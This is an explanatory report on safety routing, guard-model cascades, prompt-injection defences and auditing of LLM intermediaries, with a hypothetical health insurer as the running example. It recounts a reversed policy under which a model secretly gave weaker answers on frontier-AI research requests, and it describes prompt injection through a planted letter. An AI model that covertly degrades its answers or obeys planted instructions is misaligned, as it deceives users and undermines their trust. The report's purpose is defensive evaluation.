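More than 91% of the flagged requests are harmless, even though the classifier classifies almost every request correctly. Harmless requests outnumber dangerous ones 999 to 1, so even a small error rate on the harmless ones produces more false flags than there are dangerous requests. OpenAI compares this with testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

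Distress is even rarer. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. At that rate, the same classifier would flag 475 messages correctly and 9,995 incorrectly. These false alarms could explain many of the complaints about harmless emotional messages being rerouted, even if OpenAI didn't intend to restrict them.

Reducing false alarms improves the accuracy of the flags far more than raising detection does. If the classifier flagged 85% fewer harmless requests, or 0.15% of them, it would produce about 1,500 false alarms, and 39% of flagged requests would be dangerous. Raising detection from 95% to 99% would catch only 40 more dangerous requests.

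Those 40 requests may still be worth catching. Suppose the insurer could reach 99% detection only by doubling the false-alarm rate to 2%, and each extra false alarm costs a customer 5 cents' worth of inconvenience. The additional 9,990 false alarms would cost about $500, or $12.50 for each additional dangerous request caught. That is worth paying if the request would have led to a fraudulent claim for thousands of dollars. No price makes sense for a biological weapon, so the hard limit in RADE applies. Anthropic's decision to start with a very broad classifier follows the same logic.

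A second check reduces false alarms, which is one reason to build a monitor in two stages. Suppose a slower model reviews the 10,940 flagged requests, confirms 90% of the dangerous ones and clears 90% of the harmless ones. That leaves 855 correct flags and 999 false alarms, but the system now misses 145 dangerous requests instead of 50. Having the insurer's employees review all 10,940 flagged requests at $4 each would cost $43,760, or about $46 for every dangerous request among them.

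The large share of false alarms is also the best argument for switching models instead of refusing. Refusing would leave 9,990 people with harmless requests without an answer. If the weaker model is right 5 percentage points less often, switching would give them about 500 more wrong answers, which is a much smaller harm. But switching also sends the 950 dangerous requests to the weaker model, so it makes sense only if that model refuses them or can't help much with them. Controlled tests are needed to show whether routing reduces harm in practice.

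### Whether to tell the user

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, the visible fallbacks covered biology and cybersecurity. Fable would still answer a third category, requests to help develop frontier AI models, but Anthropic would deliberately make those answers less useful without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the policy appeared in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card and that Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

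Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, said it was appalling to lose access to the best tools in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Anthropic apologized and reversed the policy the next day. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and API customers would get a reason for each refusal. Opus 5 has since replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback model.

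*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic argued for secrecy. The company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden safeguard can target a narrower set of requests, so Anthropic could release it quickly with very few false alarms.

But secrecy makes each false alarm much more harmful. A researcher who sees a notice loses a few minutes and can use another tool, while one who gets deliberately weakened code without a notice might spend days looking for a mistake of their own. If a hidden safeguard wrongly affects 100 people and a visible one affects 1,000, the hidden one still does more damage when each of its errors wastes days, because that is far more than ten times a few minutes.

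Hidden safeguards are also hard to correct, because people who don't know a classifier has wrongly flagged them can't report the error. Once a company has admitted to secretly weakening some answers, its customers may suspect it whenever they get a poor answer.

The notice settled only part of the dispute. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else's. That objection still applies when the restriction is visible. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop the category.

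A business with a gateway can also detect a secret model switch more easily than a hidden restriction. The Codex subscriber found the switch because the log showed a different model's name. Fable's hidden restriction would have left the model's name unchanged, so the insurer could have noticed it only by testing the quality of the answers.

The insurer has to decide what to tell its customers. If its router moves a customer to a more careful model, a short note under the reply does no harm, but it shouldn't suggest that she has done something wrong. A customer blocked on suspicion of fraud needs a way to reach an employee, because the suspicion may well be wrong.

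## Tests of whether safety routing reduces harm

Vendors' figures on live rerouting mix the effect of switching models with the effect of improving them. Researchers can separate the two by giving every model in a pool the same dangerous requests, scoring all the answers, and calculating how much harm each way of choosing a model would have caused. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) did this with 44 models and 393 requests from HELM Safety, a public benchmark, covering seven categories of harmful material. Two AI judges had scored every response, and the paper counted a response as harmful if either judge did.

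### Predicting which model will respond harmfully

Their router doesn't rate how dangerous a request is. It estimates how likely each model is to respond harmfully to it, using the words of the request and a separate statistical model for each LLM. For request $x$, it picks the model $i$ with the lowest score

$$s_i(x) = w\,p_i(x) + (1-w)\,\bar{p}_i$$

where $p_i(x)$ is the predicted chance of a harmful response and $\bar{p}_i$ is that model's average predicted chance over all requests. The weight $w$ controls how much the individual request matters. At $w = 1$ the router relies entirely on its prediction for that request. At $w = 0$ it ignores the request and always uses the model that it expects to be safest on average. Bhatti and Vaddina tuned $w$ on the training data.

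### Honest and hindsight baselines

Whether such a router looks useful depends on how the researcher picks the best fixed model to compare it with. Suppose the health insurer has two models and has tested them on requests about fraud and misuse of medicines. After launch, people also start sending messages about self-harm, which it never tested:

| | Harmful responses on tested topics | Harmful responses on the new topic |
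|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 20% |
| Model B | 8% | 10% |

The insurer would have chosen model A, which responds harmfully to 20% of the new messages. Someone who had already seen the scores on the new topic would have chosen model B, which responds harmfully to 10%. A router with a rate of 15% would be better than model A but worse than model B.

Model A is the *honest baseline*, the best fixed model according to the training data, which an operator can actually use. Model B is the *hindsight baseline*, the fixed model with the lowest harm on the test answers. The hindsight baseline can never do worse than the honest one on those answers, so comparing any router with it makes the router look worse than it would be in practice.

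Bhatti and Vaddina measured how much this matters. In each of five rounds they held out whole categories of request, trained the router and picked the honest baseline on the rest, and then scored everything on the held-out categories. They used 200 random pairs of models as well as the full pool:

| Harmful responses to new categories | Pools of 2 models | All 44 models |
|---|---|---|
| Honest baseline | 23.0% | 11.3% |
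| Router | 22.3% | 8.2% |
| Hindsight baseline | 18.7% | 0.0% |

The router beat the honest baseline by 0.7 percentage points with two models and by 3.1 points with 44. It lost to the hindsight baseline by 3.6 and 8.2 points, respectively. So whether the router reduces or increases harm on the same requests depends on the baseline.

With 44 models, the hindsight baseline scores zero because in every round at least one model happened to give no harmful responses to the held-out requests. The safest model overall responded harmfully to 3.3% of all 393 requests, so the baseline used different models in different rounds. Even a perfect router could only have tied with it.

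The accuracy benchmark LLMRouterBench also picks its best fixed model in hindsight, but Bhatti and Vaddina found that doing so made no difference with its full pool of 20 models. The problem they describe arises mainly when test requests differ from training requests.

### How the router achieved its gain

Even the router's gain over the honest baseline came mostly from choosing one model for all requests, rather than from matching models to requests. In 91% of the two-model tests, the router sent every held-out request to the same model as the honest baseline. In nearly all the remaining tests, it sent every request to the other model. A rule that picks the model with the lowest average predicted harm achieved 98% of the router's gain with two models and all of it with 44.

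The test in effect compared two ways of choosing a single model, by predicted harm or by harm observed in training. With all 44 models, the two methods chose differently in only two of the five rounds, so the 3.1-point gain comes from those two rounds.

The router did much better on familiar kinds of request. When Bhatti and Vaddina split the requests at random, so that the same categories could appear in both training and testing, it beat even the hindsight baseline, by 2.4 points with two models and by 1.5 to 3.6 points across the pool sizes. It routed requests to more than one model in at least 59% of the tests.

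This is because the router's predictions were better with the random split (AUROC 0.86) than with new categories (0.65). A router trained on copyright requests can learn which models tend to reproduce protected text. Without such requests in its training data, it has to predict this from how those models handled other topics.

Bhatti and Vaddina estimated from simulated predictions that a router relying fully on its predictions for each request would need an AUROC of about 0.79 with two models, or 0.68 with 44, to match the honest baseline on new categories. Their best real predictions, made using a text encoder with eight billion parameters, reached 0.69, just above the lower threshold.

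Switching also raised harm most on the requests that most models handled badly. Leaving the honest baseline raised harm by an average of 0.7 points on requests where fewer than 15% of models responded harmfully, and by 33 points where 50% to 70% did. Some of that increase is automatic because such requests leave more room for harm, but the pattern remains after adjusting for this.

The insurer's ordinary questions probably resemble last month's, so a random split of past messages fairly tests how a router would handle them. Dangerous requests are rarer and more likely to be of a kind the router has never seen. The insurer should therefore withhold whole topics, such as every message about self-harm, when training a safety router, then test it on those topics against a fixed model that was also chosen without them.

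### How much depends on the data

The router's gain depends on which judge scores the responses. With 44 models, the gain falls from 3.1 points to 1.0 if only one judge's scores count, and to zero if only the other's count. With two models, it stays between 0.6 and 0.9 points. The judges agreed on 83% of responses but disagreed about which model was safest.

The results also depend heavily on the copyright category, which accounts for 100 of the 393 requests. In two-model pools, holding out whole categories instead of splitting at random widened the gap between the honest and hindsight baselines by 4.1 points, but by only 1.1 points when copyright was excluded. Results driven by copyrighted text are weak evidence for an insurer worried about medical advice.

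Bhatti and Vaddina also compared the two baselines on six other safety datasets. By the test they had set in advance, new categories clearly widened the gap on three of all seven datasets. On the largest, AIR-Bench 2024, with 87 models and 5,694 prompts, the gap was only 0.5 points. A baseline can therefore mislead, but the problem was large on only one of the seven.

A better router might still help. With pairs of HELM models, a perfect router would have cut harm by about 8 points compared with the honest baseline, more than ten times what the real one achieved. On another dataset, HarmBench, the cut would have been about 6 points. For 14 of the 16 attack methods, the model that was safest overall on HarmBench was not the safest, so the models have different weaknesses. As with the accuracy oracle, though, part of the perfect router's gain is luck.

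### Safe models that refuse harmless requests

A model that refused everything would have a harm rate of zero. In the HELM pool, the model with the lowest harm rate refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model. A router that minimizes only harm would still send requests to that model.

Suppose the insurer receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are dangerous, and a typical model refuses 2% of the harmless ones. If the ratio of 1.62 held for ordinary traffic, the safest model would refuse about 12,400 more harmless requests. It would also give about 300 fewer harmful responses, because the average HELM model responded harmfully to 34% of dangerous requests and the safest to 3%. That is about 41 extra refusals for each harmful response avoided. To judge whether this tradeoff is reasonable, the insurer needs to measure both harmful responses and refusals of harmless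 requests. It is reasonable if the harmful response could have led to a serious injury, but not if it would have quoted a few lines of a song.

### Agents that meet the danger after the choice

Routing before a task begins has an extra limitation with agents. In a *prompt injection* attack, someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read. For example, a letter attached to an insurance claim might contain hidden instructions to approve the payment. The router picks a model before the agent opens the letter, so it can't detect the attack.

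Bhatti and Vaddina measured the most that such a router could achieve on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using agents under attack. Choosing the best model for every task with perfect foresight would have lowered the rate of successful attacks by at most two percentage points compared with the honest baseline.

A defence around a single model did far more than routing. With GPT-4o, the strongest defence tested cut the rate of successful attacks from 47.7% to 6.8%. The choice of model still matters. The safest configuration in the AgentDojo pool, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a harm rate of 0.2%, which left a router almost nothing to improve. An insurer using a vulnerable model could gain a lot by switching to a safer one, but much less by choosing a model for each task.

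The same data include one case where risk routing clearly helped. Bhatti and Vaddina tested settings that send risky-looking tasks to a safer model and the rest to a cheap one. Thirteen settings had less harm than the best fixed alternatives with the same planned budget and still completed at least 70% of tasks. In twelve of them, the cheap model was already safe on its own, so the safer model added nothing. In the other, the cheap model had a harm rate of 5.9%, and routing cut it to 0.3%. Risk routing can therefore reduce harm when the cheap model is unsafe and the risk is visible in the request.

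These results are dated, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o are both more than two years old. They also cover mainly one family of attacks, the only one that all 28 configurations had completed. *ROPE* (2026), a paper that proposes a defence of its own, reports results for somewhat newer models on another benchmark, AgentDyn. One of the rival defences it tests is Progent, which restricts the tools an agent may use:

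| Model | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, Progent | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.6% | 14.6% | 46.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.8% | 7.0% | 36.7% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 61.8% | 17.1% | 65.0% | 10.0% |

Without a defence, the best and worst models differ by 12 points. Progent lowers the attack success rate by 35 to 45 points, but it also stops agents from completing most of their tasks, even when nobody is attacking them. Another defence, PFI, did better than Progent on both measures, reducing the attack success rate on GPT-4o-mini to 3.4% while letting the model complete 15% of its tasks. Before adopting a defence, the insurer has to check how many legitimate claims its agent can still process.

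Bhatti and Vaddina found that attackers can influence whether a model notices planted instructions, so they favour using controls outside the model to limit what an agent can do.

### Routing between safety classifiers

Other researchers use routing to choose the model that checks for danger, while the model that answers stays the same. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses two *guard models*, which classify prompts and responses as safe or harmful. The small one has one billion parameters and the large one has eight billion.

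Lee and colleagues trained their router to identify items that the small guard gets wrong and the large one gets right, since only those benefit from the large guard. The router uses the small guard's internal representation of each item, which the small guard has to compute anyway. They trained the router on the WildGuardMix dataset and tested it on six sets, two of them from the same source.

The router sent about 20% of items to the large guard. The router's average F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful items caught, was 0.755. The small guard alone scored 0.672, and the large guard alone scored about 0.750. On ToxicChat, a set of 5,083 prompts, checking every prompt took 75 seconds with the router and 149 seconds with the large guard alone.

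| Test set | Flags that were right, small guard → router | Harmful items caught, small guard → router | Router's F1 minus the large guard's |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix prompts | 82% → 93% | 69% → 68% | +0.017 |
| WildGuardMix responses | 68% → 84% | 66% → 65% | +0.022 |
| ToxicChat | 22% → 45% | 55% → 57% | +0.019 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 57% → 71% | 80% → 83% | −0.024 |
| XSTest | 86% → 95% | 83% → 84% | −0.013 |
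| HarmBench | 73% → 81% | 86% → 90% | +0.004 |

Most of the improvement over the small guard comes from fewer false alarms. The share of harmful items caught changed by no more than four points on any test set, and it fell slightly on both WildGuardMix sets. Fewer false alarms still help operators, but the reduction in missed harm is small.

The last column suggests that SafeRoute agrees with *False Floors* more than it seems to, although SafeRoute's router beat the small guard even on data from new sources. Compared with always using the large guard, the router gained about 0.02 on both test sets from its training source, and its gains and losses on the other four nearly cancel. These differences are small, but they fit the pattern that routing beats a good fixed model mainly on familiar data. SafeRoute's main benefit is that it matches the large guard's performance in about half the computing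 time.

The design of its router also matters. Sending items to the large guard whenever the small one was unsure gave an average F1 of about 0.74 and used the large guard more often. Confidence-based cascades have the same weakness. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) describes a safety monitor that instead predicts, as each request arrives, how much a second check would help, so it doesn't need to rank a batch first.

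The first check that needs the least compute is a *probe*, a tiny classifier that reads the internal activations of the model already handling the request. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes earlier work in which a probe passed suspicious cases to an LLM classifier. The pair kept most of the LLM classifier's performance and used little more compute than the probe alone. A business can use a probe only if it has access to the model's activations, which vendors of closed models don't normally provide.

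*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) compares a simple statistical classifier with a neural network and finds that only 23% of their errors overlap on one dataset, so they are a good pair to combine. Its system, GuardChain, first checks prompts against a list of suspicious text patterns, then runs a classifier on an ordinary processor, and sends only the unresolved prompts to a neural network. In the AgentDojo pool, one model was close to perfect, so the others had little to add. Two detectors built in different ways may complement each other better than two general-purpose LLMs do.

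### Tiers of oversight in medicine

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tested a form of risk routing modelled on hospital staff. LLM agents act as nurses, physicians and specialists in up to three tiers. For each case, a recruiter picks the roles and a router assigns them to tiers. Each agent reports a risk level, its confidence, its reasoning and whether to escalate. If any agent recommends escalation, the case can move up a tier, although the next tier may send it back. A final agent reads all the agents' output and makes the decision.

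With Gemini 2.5 Pro in every role, the system did better than the ten alternatives on four tests:

| Test | One model, plain prompt | Best alternative | Tiered system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate replies to adversarial medical prompts | 48.5% | 60.6% | 64.6% |
| Multiple-choice questions on health and safety | 90.8% | 91.3% | 92.0% |
| Triage choices that match a given ethical priority | 53.2% | 57.1% | 62.0% |
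| Resistance to attacks that use images | 84.7% | 89.2% | 90.3% |

Most of the leads over the best alternative are small compared with the variation between runs. The triage result is the clearest. A fifth test, MedSafetyBench, is hard to interpret because the paper's text defines the score as harmfulness, so lower is safer, but its results table treats the highest score as the best. The tiered system scored highest, so it is either the safest or the most harmful of the 11 methods.

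The comparison with a plain prompt also doesn't isolate the effect of routing, since the tiered system makes many more model calls. A closer test compared the version with escalation to one that put all the agents in a single tier, and the version with escalation scored more than 3.2% higher. This suggests that escalation helps, though the improvement is much smaller than the gap between a plain prompt and the full system on some tests.

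Kim, Jeong and colleagues also varied which models they put in each tier. Putting the most capable models in the first tier was nearly as safe as using them everywhere, while putting weaker models first was less safe. This conflicts with the usual cascade design, which starts with cheap models. Strong models probably help most in the first tier because a case moves up only if a model there flags it as dangerous. If a cheap first tier misses 20% of dangerous cases, even a perfect specialist in a higher tier can't catch them. SafeRoute avoids some of this problem by training a separate router to detect the small guard model's mistakes. An insurer without such a router should probably send medical questions to a strong model first.

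The agents often requested human help even when they were highly confident. When they did so with more than 90% confidence, they had usually rated the risk as high or critical. A gateway that escalates only uncertain answers would have missed those cases. In a separate study, doctors' feedback raised the system's triage accuracy from 40% to 60%.

Some medical tests of two-model systems have the same flaw as a hindsight baseline, because they use the answer key to choose which questions the second model retries. In *A 2-Tiered Rescue Protocol to Mitigate Difficulty-Based Failures*, a fast model answers 316 questions from a German medical exam, and a reasoning model retries only those the fast one got wrong. The reasoning model therefore could not replace a right answer with a wrong one, and the combined score is an upper limit for a real cascade.

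None of these studies measured harm to patients. The review *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* proposes sorting tasks into three tiers by how much damage an error could do, whether staff could reverse it, and how much human judgment the task requires. It bases the tiers on expert assessment because nobody has yet run a prospective trial of LLMs in intensive care.

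## Whether an intermediary delivers the model it names

Every test described so far assumes that the model named on a reply produced it. Customers who buy directly from the vendor have little reason to doubt this, but those who go through an intermediary usually can't check, because the intermediary fills in the name.

Encryption doesn't ensure that an intermediary delivers the model it names. The customer's software encrypts each request only as far as the intermediary, which decrypts it and opens a second connection to the vendor. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the intermediary can then read the request, change its instructions, send it to another model or edit the answer. The intermediary also controls the token count that determines the bill. It needs some of this access, since it can't convert a request into another vendor's format without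 reading it.

Cheating can be profitable and hard to notice. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes *model substitution*, in which a provider secretly runs a different model from the one it advertises, possibly for only some requests. Suppose the health insurer pays for its large model, which costs the intermediary 5 cents per answer, but the intermediary secretly sends one request in ten to the small model, which costs 0.1 cents. The intermediary's costs fall by almost 10%, and accuracy on questions like the one about the second knee operation falls from 90% to 86%. To have an 80% chance of noticing that drop, the insurer would need to score about 1,000 answers from the intermediary and another 1,000 from the vendor.

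### Resellers behind 187 research papers

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs". These services resell access to vendors' models through the reseller's own accounts, don't document where requests go, and serve countries that the vendors exclude. By following web addresses in published research code, Zhang and colleagues found 17 such services in 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 had shut down by the time of writing.

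The researchers audited three of these services in late 2025 by comparing eight models from each with the official versions. The largest gap was for Gemini 2.5 Flash on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The model answered 83.8% correctly through Google but only about 37% through each reseller, a drop of up to 47 points. On a legal benchmark, it scored 40 to 43 points lower through the resellers.

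They also tried to identify each model by *fingerprinting*, which means sending a fixed set of questions and finding the known model whose answers are most similar. Of the 24 combinations of reseller and model, 11 (46%) matched the wrong model:

| Model advertised | Model that the answers matched | Resellers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open model | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model | 1 |
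| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat, which doesn't reason at length | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A March version of DeepSeek-V3, or Gemma 2 9B | 2 |

Four of these mismatches point to a larger or newer model than the advertised one, which a reseller trying to save money would be unlikely to substitute. The fingerprints also fit poorly with the accuracy results. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that lost 47 points, passed the identity test at all three resellers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model but cut its reasoning to reduce costs.

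GPT-5 shows the opposite pattern. At the two resellers where its fingerprint matched GLM-4-9B, it lost only 2 to 8 points on a competition maths exam. Qwen2.5-7B, which is about the same size as GLM-4-9B, scored 3% when the researchers ran it on that exam. So either the fingerprint was wrong or the resellers sent only some requests to a small model.

In trials on servers whose models the researchers knew, fingerprinting wrongly rejected 3% of the servers running the model they named and missed 5% of swaps. At a 3% error rate, false rejections would account for less than one of the 11 mismatches. But the trials covered only three kinds of swap and didn't measure how often a reseller's extra instructions would make a genuine model fail the test.

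The resellers also distorted safety tests. Under one jailbreak attack, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a harmfulness score of 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers. Someone who tested the model through a reseller would have concluded that it was safer than it is.

### Twenty relays, tested twice

Wu and colleagues tested 20 intermediaries, which they call relays, that sell access to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the vendors, and the rest charged the same or more. For each model, they picked 25 questions that it normally answers correctly and that at least two cheaper models usually miss. They asked each question five times through the relay and five times through the vendor, and flagged the relay if the gap in accuracy passed a statistical threshold.

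They flagged seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the other ten. If price made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time (p = 0.07). That suggests the cheap relays were worse but doesn't establish it. Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and loss of accuracy, though 24 data points are too few to rule one out.

The flagged relays fell short by very different amounts. The worst relay answered 41% of the Opus questions correctly, compared with 100% for Anthropic. Another was flagged for answering 94% of the Astra questions correctly, compared with 99% for OpenAI's own service.

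The researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of relay and model. Nine were flagged both times, five only the first time and two only the second. One relay that charged the official price scored slightly better than OpenAI in the first test and 25 points worse in the second. Some of its answers treated the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature as not yet awarded, while others to the same question were correct. This suggests that part of its traffic was reaching an older model, which a single favorable test would have missed.

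Four relays returned a total of 30 tool calls even though the request had forbidden them, and one relay produced 24 of these. None appeared in the second round. The tool was a harmless dummy, but an unrequested call would matter far more if the insurer's agent could approve payments.

Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the vendor did for identical requests. For one question, OpenAI counted 36 tokens and two relays counted 4,416, most of them at the lower price for cached text. Wu and colleagues could check account balances at six relays, and the charges matched the reported tokens to the cent. One of the six had reported a large surplus, so its customers were paying for the extra tokens. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, a surplus like this makes the input for a 36-token question 17 times as expensive, but adds only about 12% to the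 cost of an insurer's prompt with 5,000 tokens of policy terms.

### Why a flag does not prove substitution

A relay can run the right model and still score badly, because it may add instructions, reduce reasoning or reuse old answers. In an early trial by Wu and colleagues, Opus answered 6 of 40 questions correctly with an instruction about refusals in the prompt and 20 of 40 without it. One relay was flagged in the second round only because it refused 29 of 135 requests, all of them harmless. The relay with about 60,000 extra tokens seems to wrap each request in instructions for a coding assistant, which could also explain its wrong answers.

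Some flags are also less certain than the statistics suggest. The test treats five answers to the same question as independent, but a model that gets a question wrong once will often get it wrong again.

Passing the test doesn't prove that a relay is honest, either. Wu and colleagues simulated cheating relays by mixing Astra's answers with those of cheaper models. The test always detected the substitution when a quarter of the answers came from Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 4% of the time when a quarter came from OpenAI's own GPT-6 Luna. The detection rate rose to 78% when Luna supplied half the answers.

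Neither audit shows how often the large, established platforms deliver the wrong model. Zhang and colleagues excluded OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure because both document where requests go. Wu and colleagues withhold the names of the relays they tested, which they found through chatbot recommendations, community lists and web searches, not by random sampling.

### Malicious and hijacked gateways

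Some intermediaries are criminal. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 28 paid routers from online shops and 400 free ones from public communities. Nine inserted malicious code into replies, 17 accessed Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted, and one stole cryptocurrency from a planted wallet. Two attacked only under certain conditions, so a short test could easily have missed them.

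Wu and colleagues found no confirmed case of injected code in 3,332 responses, which is consistent with Liu and colleagues' results. If 2.1% of relays inject code, as in Liu and colleagues' larger sample, a group of 20 would contain no such relay about 65% of the time. Wu and colleagues also sent harmless, one-off requests with no credentials to steal.

A business that runs its own gateway avoids dishonest operators but still has to trust the software. In March 2026, attackers published two versions of the gateway LiteLLM that contained a program for stealing credentials. They were available for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) traces the attack to a compromised security scanner that could read LiteLLM's long-lived release credentials. The malicious versions may have exposed credentials from more than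 2,500 organizations (Ofonagoro, 2026, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*).

LiteLLM was attacked again on October 21. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that LiteLLM had accidentally published in a public repository in May. According to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026), LiteLLM had noticed the mistake and removed the file but never revoked the key. The malicious version stayed on Python's public package index for about two hours and had about 49,000 downloads. Less than five hours after uploading it, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon credentials to find which AI models they could reach.

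Businesses that used LiteLLM's official container image (a ready-to-run package) were unaffected in March because the image used fixed versions of its components. In October, the malicious release also reached LiteLLM's container registries, so that precaution alone was no longer enough.

Many gateways are exposed even without such an attack. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) scanned about 3,000 LiteLLM gateways reachable from the internet and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login. A gateway is a valuable target because it holds the keys for every vendor the business uses, so each vendor the insurer adds for reliability gives a thief another key to steal.

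### Tests that use only the answers

The simplest check is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues defeated this by adding a hidden instruction that told models from other companies to call themselves Llama. Even without the instruction, the models gave their family name but couldn't reliably state their size. Programs that recognize a model's writing style can tell different models apart about 98% of the time, but Cai and colleagues found that they did no better than guessing at telling a model from a lower-precision copy of it.

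Another approach compares *output distributions*. The auditor sends the same prompts many times to the intermediary and to a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets of answers could have come from the same source. One such test missed 19% of the model swaps that Zhang and colleagues set up. Honest hosts complicate the comparison by choosing different settings, such as the *temperature*, which controls how random the answers are.

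*API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test that allows for those settings. The auditor runs its own copy of the advertised model and scores each answer by

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here $s_t$ measures how improbable the answer's $t$-th token is under the model, and $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance of that measure under the model at that point. An honest host's settings shift all the scores together, so the test first adjusts the temperature until the scores centre on zero. Individual answers from a substitute model remain improbable after this adjustment, and the test counts those with $z$ above 3.

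When a different model answered 10% of 200 requests, API-TAIL detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two older tests, adjusted to tolerate the same range of honest configurations, never detected it in the settings where the researchers compared them. But in one setting where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, API-TAIL never detected the substitution when the substitute answered 10% of requests, and detected it only 7% of the time at 25%. API-TAIL also requires the model's weights, so nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI could use it to check a closed model like Claude or GPT-6.

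API-TAIL provides some indirect evidence about OpenRouter, an established platform. It tested 26 hosts through OpenRouter that appeared honest from their documentation and a short check, and its test flagged none of them more than 6.9% of the time. If many of the hosts had been using very different models, the rate should have been much higher. A host that used a close relative of the named model could still have passed.

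Cai and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider could also recognize benchmark questions and send only those to the real model. Token probabilities give stronger evidence of which model answered than text does, but many services don't return them.

### Signatures and sealed hardware

Vendors could make tampering detectable by digitally signing their replies. Only the vendor holds the secret key needed to create the signature, so the customer's software could detect any change an intermediary made to a signed reply. The signature would have to cover the request, the model's name and the token counts as well as the answer. Otherwise an intermediary could alter the request and pass on the vendor's signed answer to the altered version.

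A signature doesn't stop the intermediary from reading the request or prove that the vendor counted the tokens correctly. A signature at the end of a long reply also comes too late for an agent that has already acted on the beginning. According to Liu and colleagues, as cited in Crosley's *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), no major provider signs its tool calls, and none of the four agent frameworks they tested checked replies for tampering.

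*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a prototype that needs no cooperation from vendors. It uses an *enclave*, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's operator can't read or change. The hardware can issue an *attestation*, a signed statement identifying exactly which program is running inside the enclave.

The intermediary publishes the source code of a small forwarding program. The customer reviews the code, builds it and records its digital fingerprint. At the start of each session, the customer's software compares this fingerprint with the enclave's attestation and sends nothing unless they match. The enclave then decrypts the request, forwards it unchanged to one of the vendor addresses fixed in the program, and returns the reply unchanged. The intermediary still chooses the vendor account and handles billing, but it sees only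 metadata such as message sizes, timing and token counts.

AEGIS blocked all four types of attack that Liu and colleagues described and added about 6 milliseconds to a small request. Its guarantee depends on honest vendors, secure hardware and a careful review of the code. In a trial with ten planted flaws, one AI coding agent found eight and another found all ten. An operator might still be able to reconstruct some text from the sizes and timing of streamed messages.

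Sealing off the request is a bigger problem for a routing layer, because an intermediary that can't read a request can't choose a model based on its content, check the answer or log the text for later investigation. It could move those functions into the enclave, but then the customer would have to review a much larger program. The closest comparable gateway does more inside its enclave and has 10,434 lines of code there, compared with 1,236 for AEGIS by the same count. AEGIS therefore suits customers who have already chosen their model.

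### What a buyer can check without the intermediary's help

Zhang and colleagues recommend buying directly from the vendor wherever possible. If the insurer needs an intermediary, it can keep a small account with the vendor for comparison. Asking 25 questions five times through each route takes 250 calls, which would cost $12.50 at 5 cents each.

The choice of questions matters more than the number. Suppose the large model gets 99% of the chosen questions right and the small model gets none. If the intermediary sends one request in ten to the small model, accuracy falls to 89%, and about 100 answers from each route would probably reveal the substitution, compared with 1,000 for ordinary coverage questions. The insurer should write its own questions, make them look like normal traffic and change them regularly. It should send them through both routes on the same day with the same settings,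 and repeat the test every few weeks. Customers in countries that a vendor doesn't serve are the most likely to depend on unofficial resellers, but they can't make this comparison.

At the same time, the insurer can compare the intermediary's token count with the vendor's, then check that its own balance falls by the amount the listed prices imply. The token comparison matters more, because a matching balance shows only that the intermediary charged for the tokens it reported.

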